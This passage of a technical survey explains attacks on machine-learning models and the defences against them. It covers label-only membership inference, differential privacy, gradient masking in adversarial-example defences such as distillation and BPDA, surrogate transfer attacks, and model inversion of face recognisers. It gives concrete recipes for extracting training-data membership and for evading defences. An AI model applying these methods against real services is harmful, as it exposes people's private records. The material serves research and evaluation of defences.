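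The lender's model from the section on prediction APIs shows why this works. In logistic regression, the distance from an input to the decision boundary is its log-odds divided by the length of the weight vector, which here is √(1.5² + 0.9²) = 1.75. The applicant at (0, 0) has log-odds of 0.6 and is 0.34 from the boundary, while the applicant at (1, 0) has log-odds of 2.1 and is 1.20 away. Ranking applicants by distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the lender's confidence. Deep networks have curved boundaries, so Choquette-Choo and colleagues had to test whether distance was still a good substitute for confidence.

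When a model returns only labels, an attacker can infer whether a record was in the training data by measuring how well its label withstands changes to the record. For images, the attacker can shift or rotate the picture slightly and check whether the label stays the same, or use boundary search to find the closest picture with a different label. For other records, the attacker can add random noise many times and count how often the label stays correct. The attacker chooses the cut-off between training records and other records on a shadow model, which is trained to imitate the target.

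On a classifier for 100 types of object, the gap attack was right 83.5% of the time, and an attack using full confidence scores was right 88.1% of the time. The boundary search, using only labels, was right 88.0% of the time, or 89.2% when combined with shifted pictures. The next table shows results for other kinds of records, where the label-only attack used random noise and 10,000 queries per record.

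| Data | Gap attack | Scores, no defence | Scores, MemGuard | Labels and noise, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Movements | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census income | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard reduced the score-based attack to guessing but had no effect on the label-only attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this kind of defence "confidence masking" and compare it to gradient masking. MemGuard's noise in the confidence scores misleads attacks that use them, but the model still responds differently to its training records, and an attacker can detect the difference from its labels.

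Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest a simple test for this problem. Anyone who has the confidence scores can read off the predicted label, so an attack that uses scores should never do much worse than the gap attack, which doesn't need them. If it does, the defence has probably confused that attack without removing the information about membership. MemGuard fails this test on all four datasets. By the same reasoning, Choquette-Choo and colleagues expect rounding and top-k lists to fail against label-only attacks.

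Adversarial regularisation trains a classifier against a simulated attacker who sees its confidence scores. In tests, it brought the attack that uses those scores within three points of guessing. Label-only attacks did significantly better than that, although the defence kept them within three points of the gap attack. The defence also lowered accuracy, leaving the classifiers right on only 20% to 45% of new images.

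Limiting queries would help only a little. The boundary search needed about 2,500 queries per record, which would cost $0.25 at the price Choquette-Choo and colleagues quote, but attacks with fewer than 100 queries still beat the gap attack by four points.

Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, developed a similar boundary attack and a transfer attack that never sends the person's record to the service. In the transfer attack, the attacker labels a separate set of images with the target's outputs, trains a surrogate on them, and checks how well the surrogate predicts the record's true label. The surrogate tends to do better on the target's training records, even though it was not trained on them, because it has copied the target's behaviour.

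Li and Zhang scored each attack by the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member; random guessing scores 0.5. On one CIFAR10 classifier, the transfer attack scored 0.94 and the gap attack 0.815. On harder datasets, where the attacker had relatively few images to label, the two attacks scored about the same. Their attacks worked against most of the defences they tested, but not against heavy regularisation, which could greatly reduce the classifier's accuracy.

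Most of these classifiers had small training sets, sometimes only 2,500 images, and overfitted badly. The attackers usually had data similar to the model owner's. The results show that hiding scores gives little protection to a model that already leaks membership, but some label-only services may not leak it.

### Why average accuracy misleads

These accuracies assume that half of the candidates are members, which is rarely true outside an experiment. The label-only attack by Shokri and colleagues on shoppers flagged 99% of members, but only 60% of the people it flagged were members, so it also flagged about 66% of non-members. If an attacker tested 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data, the attack would correctly flag 99 of them and wrongly flag about 6,500 others. Only 1.5% of the people flagged would be members. With full confidence scores, that share would still be only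 about 6%.

*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) found the same weakness when it repeated the original attack on purchase records. The attack had a large advantage over guessing, but only about 67% of the records it labeled as training members were in the training set.

Average accuracy can also make a dangerous attack look harmless. An attack that identifies one member in every thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an average accuracy of about 50.03%, but the people it identifies have completely lost their privacy.

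Researchers therefore increasingly report the share of training records (members) an attack identifies when it wrongly flags very few non-members, such as 0.1%. By this measure, hiding scores may work better than the averages suggest. According to *OSLO* (2024), existing label-only attacks typically need many queries and identify few members at low false-positive rates.

### The most exposed records

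In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue that even this measure can hide serious leaks, because it still averages over everyone in the dataset. Their extreme example is a program that reveals only whether one particular person is in the training data. In a dataset of 50,000 people, an attack's true-positive rate would exceed its false-positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the program would look almost perfectly private even though that person has no privacy.

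The LiRA attack compares the target model's score for a record with the scores the record usually gets from shadow models that trained on it and from those that didn't, and calculates which group it fits better. In a test on 20,000 CIFAR10 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the images, LiRA identified 4% of members overall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For the most vulnerable image, it succeeded 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

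Training 20,000 models to test each defence would be impractical, so Aerni and colleagues trained 64 and planted 500 "canaries", records chosen to be as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real ones. Many were images with random wrong labels. A model is unlikely to label a dog as a truck unless it has memorised that mistake, so its output shows whether the image was in its training data. They put each canary in the training data of half the models.

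They tested five defences in this way, adapting the attack and the canaries where necessary. One of them, HAMP, replaces the scores with random ones in the same order. On ordinary images, LiRA identified only 2.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A label-only attack, which checked whether the label stayed the same after small shifts and reflections, identified almost three times as many. On the canaries it identified about 30%, so label-only attacks can work at very low false-positive rates when the record is unusual enough.

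Another defence trains the public model only on synthetic images, made with the help of a private model. It seemed one of the most private defences when Aerni and colleagues averaged the attack's success over ordinary images, but the attack identified 72.2% of its canaries. A third defence, SELENA, trains the public model on each record using only the outputs of models that were not trained on that record. This can fail if the training data contains a near-copy of the record, because a model trained on the copy can pass on information about the original. Adding a duplicate raised the attack's success on mislabelled images from 13.8% to 52.7%.

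All of these tests used CIFAR10, and planted mislabelled images are an unusually severe test. But the 99.9% result came from an image already in the dataset, and real collections of medical or financial records also contain errors and rare cases. People with rare conditions may be harmed most by membership inference and also be the easiest to identify.

### A limit that doesn't depend on the output

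Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce different models. Let M(D) be the model that results from data D, and let D′ be the same data with one record added or removed. Training is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

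A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit.

To apply this to membership inference, let S contain every model that would lead the attacker to call a particular record a member. If the record was in the training data, the probability of S is the attack's true-positive rate, TPR. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate, FPR. The definition therefore gives

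TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With ε = 1, a negligible δ and an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. The limit is 2.0% with ε = 3 and 14.8% with ε = 5. When ε is above about 6.9, this formula allows a TPR of 100%.

The limit holds for every record, including the mislabelled and unusual ones. It is the same for an attacker who sees a single label as for one with full scores, unlimited queries or even the weights, because each learns about the record only through the trained model. But a person who contributes several records gets less protection. With three records, an ε of 1 becomes an ε of 3.

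At each step, the usual training method, DP-SGD, clips the gradient of each record in a small batch to a maximum length, adds up the clipped gradients, and adds random noise to the total. With a maximum length of 2, for example, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6). Choquette-Choo and colleagues used a maximum length of 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Every step reveals a little more about the records, so ε grows as training continues.

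The noise hides individual records but also makes it harder to learn from them, especially rare ones. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) concluded that private training rarely offered an acceptable balance between privacy and accuracy on complex tasks. Choquette-Choo and colleagues could match the accuracy of their undefended models only with an ε above 100, which guarantees almost no privacy. Aerni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing techniques could not combine high accuracy on CIFAR10 with an ε of 8 or less. Even an ε of 8 is too high to give a useful limit in the example above.

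Owners can lose less accuracy with DP-SGD by starting from a network already trained on public data. This combination gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy in experiments by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, although DP-SGD then protects only the private records.

DP-SGD can also help when ε is far too large to give a meaningful guarantee. Aerni and colleagues tuned it to reach 91% accuracy on CIFAR10 with an ε above 100 million. Attacks on the other defences with similar accuracy had true-positive rates at least 5.5 times as high on their canaries. When they pushed accuracy to about 92%, DP-SGD no longer gave reasonable protection either. Without a guarantee, these results are evidence only about the attacks they tried, and a better attack might do more damage.

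### Weak signals from language models

Large language models are usually much harder targets. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger models train on more data and see each text fewer times, so each one leaves a weaker trace. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) adds that models often respond similarly to members and non-members, which makes the signal hard to isolate. For example, a news report that wasn't in the training data may share most of its phrases with reports that were.

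Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller collection of records. In one set of results in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), attacks identified only about 1% to 7.5% of these records at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 1% for guessing, even though fine-tuning might be expected to leave a stronger trace.

Some researchers look for the signal inside the model instead. According to *AttenMIA* (2026), membership inference on language models often requires access to hidden states, the intermediate values a model computes while producing its answer. Someone with only query access to a commercial chatbot can't see these.

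Other attacks test a whole collection of texts at once. Suppose a publisher wants to know whether a company trained on its archive of 10,000 articles, and it uses an attack that flags about 52% of texts that were in the training data and 50% of texts that weren't. The attack should flag about 5,200 articles if the archive was in the training data, and about 5,000, give or take 50, if it wasn't. That difference is four times the typical random variation, so the publisher would have good evidence about the archive but almost none about any single article. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the publisher can measure the false positive rate on comparable articles the company couldn't have used.

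## Gradient masking in defences against adversarial examples

MemGuard stopped attackers who used the confidence scores but not those who ignored them, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared this to gradient masking. Most of what researchers know about gradient masking comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. For instance, a small change to a photograph of a stop sign can make a classifier label it a yield sign.

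*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later work showed to be ineffective. Gradient masking is one of the most common reasons they failed.

### Searching with the gradient

Researchers usually limit how much each pixel may change. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a common limit is 8/255 (about 0.03) for small colour photographs and 0.3 for handwritten digits.

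Small changes to an image can have a large effect if they all push in the same direction. Suppose a classifier tells sevens from ones by multiplying each of 784 pixel values by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adding the results. A positive total means "7" and a negative total means "1". For one picture of a seven, the total is 4.14. An attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.053 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. This reduces the total by 784 × 0.1 × 0.053 = 4.16, so the classifier answers "1". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.15.

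The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel once, in the direction the gradient gives:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here L is the classifier's loss for the correct label y, and ε is the most that each pixel can change. In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which also moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit.

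### A slope that rounds to zero

Suppose the owner multiplies the lead by ten. This leaves every label the same but pushes the probabilities closer to 0 or 1. The probability of "7", q, is the logistic function of the lead, so its slope is q(1 − q) times the slope of the lead.

| | Original | Lead multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of "7" over "1" | 4.14 | 41.4 |
| Probability of "1" | 1.6% | about 10^−18 |
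| Computed slope of the probability of "7" | −1.2 | 0 |
| Change per pixel that produces the answer "1" | 0.053 | 0.053 |

The calculated slope is 0 because 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 − 10^−18 to 1. The computer therefore stores q as exactly 1 and calculates 1 − q as 0. An attack that follows this slope leaves the starting picture unchanged, although the same small change would still fool the classifier. The attacker can fix this by following the lead instead of the probability, because the lead falls by 784 for each unit of change.

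### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed a defence that unintentionally had much the same effect. In defensive distillation, the owner trains a network that divides its logits by a number T, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. The owner then trains a second network of the same size, at the same temperature, on the probabilities the first network gives for each training picture, and runs the second network with T = 1. The first network's probabilities show, for example, that a certain seven looks a little like a one. Papernot and colleagues hoped that learning from these probabilities would reduce overfitting and remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie.

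Defensive distillation appeared to work very well. On handwritten digits, an existing attack succeeded 91% of the time at temperature T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the first attack failed. Because training divides the logits by 100, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay large when the owner sets T back to 1. The total size of a picture's logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again before calculating the gradient and made two other small changes to the attack. The modified attack made the network give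 the wrong answer they had chosen on 96.4% of pictures, changing fewer than 5% of the pixels on average.

Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), used an attack that does not need probabilities at all. To make the network answer t, it minimises

f(x′) = max(the largest other logit − z_t, −κ)

With κ = 0, the objective function f reaches zero when the logit of the target class t equals the highest other logit. With a larger κ, the attack continues until t's logit exceeds the highest other logit by κ. The attack succeeded on every picture with all three distance measures Carlini and Wagner used.

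Distillation had some effect. On one measure, the average distance to an adversarial example rose from 0.33 to 0.60 for CIFAR10 photographs, but only from 1.76 to 2.2 for digits. Raising the temperature did not increase this distance, and on digits the correlation between temperature and distance was −0.05. The earlier fall in the old attack's success rate, from 91% to 0.5%, therefore happened because the attack worked badly with large logits, and it is very little evidence that the network was robust.

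The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

### Finding the gradient in a surrogate

An attacker with only query access cannot undo gradient masking, but may not need the target's gradients. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a copy of a classifier using only the labels it returned, then found adversarial examples for the copy. The original often misclassified these examples too, a property called transferability. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that adversarial examples transfer even between different types of model, such as neural networks and decision trees.

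The attacker starts with about 100 pictures, asks the target to label them, and trains a surrogate on the answers. The attacker then makes a new picture from each old one:

new x = x + λ · sign(∇F_y(x))

where F_y is the surrogate's score for the label y that the target returned, and λ is a small step, such as 0.1. These are the directions in which the surrogate's answer changes fastest, so labels there help it learn where the target's boundary lies. The attacker gets labels for the new pictures, retrains the surrogate and repeats. The collection doubles each time, from 100 pictures to 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

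Papernot and colleagues tested this on digit classifiers they had trained through three commercial services. The classifier from MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. When they started the attack from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the figure was still 78.72%, although the surrogate classified only 67% of test digits correctly. With 800 queries, Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the examples and Google's 88.94%.

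These targets were easy because the classifiers already misread 5% to 8% of ordinary digits, and the attack changed pixels by up to 0.3, ten times the usual limit for colour photographs. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) also points out that customers trained the Google service on their own data, and that it was not Cloud Vision, which Google had trained.

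Papernot and colleagues' most informative test of the attack was against defensive distillation, on their own computer. The fast gradient sign method failed when they applied it directly to the distilled network with full access to its weights, but adversarial examples made with the same method on a surrogate fooled the distilled network at every temperature. This is probably because, as in the example above, multiplying the lead by ten changes no labels, so a surrogate trained on the labels learns the same boundary without the extreme probabilities and has usable gradients.

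### A defence that the surrogate did not defeat

Papernot and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. The table shows how often the attack succeeded directly and through a surrogate.

| Largest pixel change in training | Largest pixel change in the attack | Direct attack | Attack through a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
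| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.3% | 71.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 10.3% |

An attacker with the weights can do everything an outsider can, so a direct attack should never do worse than an outsider's attack. When training used the smaller changes, the direct attack did much worse, so the training had partly masked the gradients. When training used changes of 0.3, both attacks failed at the same size, so there was no sign that masked gradients were hiding a weakness. However, all four tests used the single-step method, and a stronger attack might have succeeded more often.

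### Steps, randomness and long calculations

Later defences obscured gradients in more complicated ways. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine were claimed to resist white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof.

Some defences process the picture with a step function, such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classification, and the score for the wrong class rises by 3 for each unit of brightness. A pixel of 0.66 is rounded to 0.7, and changing it very slightly doesn't alter the rounded value, so the slope is zero. The attacker runs the real defence but calculates the gradient as if the rounding step had a slope of 1, which gives an overall slope of 3. Raising the pixel by 0.1 to 0.76 makes the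 defence round it to 0.8, and the score rises by 0.3.

In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker replaces a non-differentiable step of the defence with a smooth approximation only when calculating the gradient. Attacks that also used the approximation to compute the classifier's answer worked much worse or not at all.

Thermometer encoding is a more elaborate defence of this kind. It turns a pixel brightness of 0.66 into ten digits, 1111110000, with a one for each tenth it exceeds. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR10 under attack was 50%, and BPDA reduced this to zero.

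Other defences add randomness. One resizes each picture by a random amount and places it at random in a larger frame, so a gradient calculated for one position may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over k random versions t_1 to t_k of the picture:

average gradient = (∇L(t_1(x), y) + … + ∇L(t_k(x), y)) / k

Expectation over transformation (EOT) finds a change to an input that fools the model under most random transformations of that input. The resizing defence's designers had dismissed an attack that accounted for more of the random choices as "computationally impossible".

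A third group of defences cleans the picture through a long series of calculations, which can make the gradient vanish. If each of 100 steps halves the slope, the final slope is about 10^−30 of the original. An attacker can get around this by searching only among pictures that the cleaning leaves unchanged. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each picture with the most similar one that its generator can produce, so the attacker can search the generator's own pictures for one that fools the classifier. A perfect cleaning step would leave that picture unchanged.

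| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as its designers reported | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding pictures | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans pictures with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences relied on obscured gradients. By their count, their attacks defeated six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. Defense-GAN's imperfect cleaning altered the generated pictures enough to make the search described above fail, and BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time.

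The two defences that did not obscure their gradients both used adversarial training. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR10 with pixel changes of up to 0.031. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced this protection. The designers reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but the new attack cut it to 30%. The encoding had weakened the attack that produced the training examples, so the network did not learn to resist strong attacks.

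### Warning signs and adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- a single-step attack works better than one with many steps;
- an attack with only query access works better than one with the weights;
- a larger limit on the changes does not make the attack succeed more often;
- an attack with no limit on the changes sometimes fails;
- random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none.

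An attacker who can change an image without limit could replace it entirely, so the classifier's accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studied classifiers that read marks on ballots, an attack that could set every pixel to any brightness still left one classifier with 16% accuracy. The researchers therefore refined their attack instead of concluding that the classifier was robust.

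The checklist can miss cases of masking, which can arise even in networks without rounding or any other obvious obstacle to gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking in networks made entirely of differentiable parts.

Testing a defence with an adaptive attack is not enough if the attack is weak. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

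### The same mistake in 2024

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a 2024 defence, makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax reduces the influence of any layer that is unusually confident. The defence seemed promising partly because, when its designers used its gradients to turn a blank image into a "cat", the result had cat-like features. This suggested that the gradients were useful.

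Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the attack that the defence's designers had used to evaluate it. They retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of the pictures, so its failure to find an adversarial example does not show that none exists.

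They then built a stronger attack. CrossMax was masking the gradients, so they replaced it with a plain average, found adversarial examples on this modified network and transferred them to the real one. They also averaged over the defence's randomness. The table shows the remaining accuracy after they added each step, on 100 pictures with changes of up to 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
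| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from the network without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

None of these techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking a defence is now mainly a matter of applying known methods rigorously.

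Attacks need checking too. In the first version of one report, a bug in the attack code let the changes to the pictures grow to ten times the permitted size. One of the defence's designers found the bug. For the corrected version, the attackers saved the altered pictures and measured the changes with a separate program. The defence still failed, although it was more robust than the first version had suggested.

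### Automating the test

If known methods are enough to break a defence, a program might be able to apply them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, language-model agents receive a defence's code and must write an attack that cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. In the conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the best combination of agents broke 87% of defences rewritten as teaching exercises but only 37% of those in researchers' original code.

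In the earlier preprint, Carlini and colleagues' best single agent got 31 of 51 defences in original code running in a usable form, made 22 differentiable and broke 11. When a defence's obscured gradients pointed in useless directions, the agent never found the right fix. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. The agents used models available by early 2025, so these success rates probably understate what newer ones can do.

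*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that simple, low-compute search algorithms break defences against adversarial examples far more effectively than people can by hand.

Tests for masking have become fairly routine. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses the 2018 checklist to argue that its defence does not obscure gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs on randomly changed inputs. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model except one, and the researchers concluded that this type masked its gradients.

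*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of a quantum machine-learning model, required each of its 50 results to pass four tests for gradient masking before the result could be published or used to claim robustness. All 50 passed, but the researchers tested only one example per result, so they could have missed masking on other inputs.

*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that no single testing procedure can handle fixed defences, randomised defences, models that combine images with text, and AI agents. Some defences clean images using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. *Auto-ART* also reports that some evaluations of these defences calculated the gradients incorrectly, which made their attacks weaker than they should have been.

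### Does masking at least raise the price?

Athalye and colleagues argue that masking gradients to slow down white-box attacks does not make a defence more robust if adversarial examples remain. In their view, a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second, and nine more seconds of computing time would not deter an attacker.

The argument for masking gradients is stronger when the attacker has to pay for queries. A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 inputs, so estimating its gradient one input at a time takes 3,073 queries. An attack with 100 steps would take about 307,000 queries and cost about $154 at Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000. If the service added random noise and the attacker repeated every query 100 times to average it out, attacking one picture would cost more than $15,000.

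But an attacker can avoid most of this cost by training a surrogate on the target model's labels. Papernot and colleagues did this with a classifier that sorted pictures of this size into 43 kinds of traffic sign. They started with 500 or 1,000 pictures and doubled the set six times, which takes at most about 64,000 queries, or $32. The attacker can then reuse the surrogate for any number of pictures. Between 64% and 69% of the adversarial examples transferred to the classifier, though the changes to the pictures were again large, at 0.3.

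*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) makes the best current case for misleading attackers who use scores to guide their queries. Its defence shifts the scores in a consistent direction instead of adding random noise, so averaging does not remove the distortion. In the paper's own tests, it held up better than two earlier defences against two adaptive attacks. It could help against an attacker who needs scores and has few queries. However, an attacker who trains only on labels can ignore the distorted scores, as with Prediction Poisoning.

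Masking also has a cost for the owner, who can no longer tell from a failed attack whether the classifier is robust.

### Defences that do not depend on hiding the gradient

Zhang and colleagues name three approaches that have held up: adversarial training, certification and randomised smoothing. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the worst case as good as possible:

minimise over the weights: the average of (the largest loss for any change δ within the limit ε)

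Nobody can calculate the largest loss exactly for a deep network, so training uses PGD to search for it, which works only if the gradients stay useful. The resulting network still makes mistakes under attack and has only limited protection against kinds of change not used in training. Training it on large images also takes a lot of computation.

Certification calculates a limit on the size of input changes below which no attack can alter the model's decision. The lender's model from the section on prediction APIs has weights of 1.5 and −0.9. If an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the log-odds can fall by at most (1.5 + 0.9) × ε. An applicant with log-odds of 0.6 therefore keeps the same decision if each feature changes by less than 0.6/2.4 = 0.25. Multiplying the weights and the constant by ten leaves this limit at 0.25, so inflating the scores does not raise it, although doing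 so made distilled networks appear more robust. Exact limits are much harder to calculate for deep networks, so researchers use cautious estimates.

Like Jin and colleagues' defence for face recognisers, randomised smoothing takes a vote among the model's answers for noisy copies of a picture, but it often uses about 1,000 copies. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, the owner can show with high probability that no change below a certain size would alter the result. This guarantee holds even if the attacker averages the noise away. Random resizing also uses noise but has no such guarantee.

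A certificate covers only changes within its stated limit. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that exceed this limit but are still hard for people to see. The classifier then gives a wrong answer with a certificate attached. The certificate is still mathematically valid, because it guarantees only that small changes to the altered picture would not change the answer, not that the answer is right.

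## Gradient masking as a defence of training data

Attackers who reconstruct training data also rely on gradients, and some defences protect the data by making those gradients useless. To invert a trained face recogniser, an attacker with its weights calculates how the score for a name changes with each pixel. In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their records. Each organisation uses its private records to calculate how the model's loss changes with each weight, then sends this gradient to a central server. The gradient can reveal those records directly.

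### How the search for a face stalls

Early attacks that searched among generated faces minimised the cross-entropy loss −log(y), where y is the recogniser's score for the target's name. The slope of this loss with respect to the target's logit is y − 1. It is −0.5 at a score of 0.5 but only −0.01 at 0.99, so the search changes the face a lot at first and hardly at all later. If heavy eyebrows are enough to raise the score to 0.99, the search may never correct a wrong jaw from the random starting face. The shrinking slope protected recognisers in the same way as gradient masking, though nobody designed it as a defence.

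Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, replaced cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance, a measure from hyperbolic geometry:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Here u is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v has 0.9999 for the target and zero for everyone else. Suppose the logits for three people change from (8, 1, 1) to (16, 1, 1). The first person's score was already 99.8%, so cross-entropy falls only from 0.0018 to 0.0000006. The Poincaré distance falls from 8.2 to 7.5, so the search still has a gradient to follow.

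On one recogniser trained on FaceScrub, the attack succeeded 94.0% of the time with the new loss and 76.0% with cross-entropy. Both tests used the same recogniser, so the 18-point difference came from the search, not from what the model had stored. The attack also keeps only the faces whose scores stay highest under random cropping, and without this step its success rate was 80.5%. These rates were measured with the usual second classifier, which Ho and colleagues found greatly overstates this attack's success.

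*Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) introduced another loss, which kept the gradients steadier than the Poincaré distance did.

### Label smoothing

An owner can also change the gradients through training. Label smoothing replaces each training label y, a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, with

y′ = (1 − α)·y + α/C

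where C is the number of classes. With three classes and α = 0.06, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), so training stops raising the correct score at 0.96. With α = −0.06 it becomes (1.04, −0.02, −0.02). No score can reach 1.04, so training keeps pushing the logits apart and the model becomes overconfident.

In *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) illustrated the effect with a classifier of points on a plane. Their attack moved a point until the classifier was 95% confident that it belonged to a chosen class. With ordinary labels, the point ended 3.23 units from the nearest training example. Positive smoothing reduced the distance to 0.65, because the classifier was highly confident only near its training data. With negative smoothing, the attack reached 95% confidence just past the decision boundary, far from any training example.

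They then ran Plug & Play Attacks against face recognisers.

| Training labels | FaceScrub: test accuracy | FaceScrub: attack success | CelebA: test accuracy | CelebA: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| Positive smoothing (α = 0.1) | 97.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| Negative smoothing (α = −0.05) | 91.5% | 14.3% | 83.6% | 26.4% |

Negative smoothing may have worked either because the recogniser stored less about each face or because the attack could no longer recover what the recogniser had stored. Struppek and colleagues found some support for both explanations. The network's internal representations of different people's photographs overlapped more, which suggests that it held less distinct information about each person. But the gradient also kept changing direction, sometimes reversing from one step to the next, and they attributed the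 attack's failure to this instability. They left open whether an attacker could adapt.

### Adapting the attack

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested this on nine defences. They made the search's steps ten times larger and replaced the Poincaré loss with either ordinary cross-entropy or cross-entropy with negative smoothing. With smoothing of α = −0.05 and hundreds of classes, the slope for the target's logit is about y − 1.05, where y is the target's score. At a score of 0.999, the slope is −0.051, compared with −0.001 under ordinary cross-entropy, so the search keeps moving. Struppek and colleagues had tried cross-entropy and larger steps, but not together.

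The table shows the attack's success before adaptation and its best result afterwards. Transfer learning here means training only the later layers on private photographs. Trap-MID plants patterns that lead the attack's search away from real faces, and MID penalises the model for retaining information about its inputs.

| Defence | FaceScrub | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% → 96.9% | 45.9% → 69.5% |
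| Negative smoothing | 10.5% → 69.2% | 34.0% → 35.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% → 87.3% | 9.2% → 30.2% |
| Transfer learning | 15.1% → 45.9% | 28.1% → 51.3% |
| MID | 39.1% → 59.0% | 47.4% → 78.1% |

The adapted attack overcame most of the apparent protection from negative smoothing on FaceScrub. It gained only two points on CelebA, where smoothing may have removed some information or the attack may need a different adaptation.

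There is better evidence that transfer learning really protects the training data. On FaceScrub, the adapted attack was less than half as successful against the model trained this way as against the undefended recogniser. The early layers never learned from the private photographs, so the model may well store less about them. But the measured success rate is only a lower limit on what a better attack could recover.

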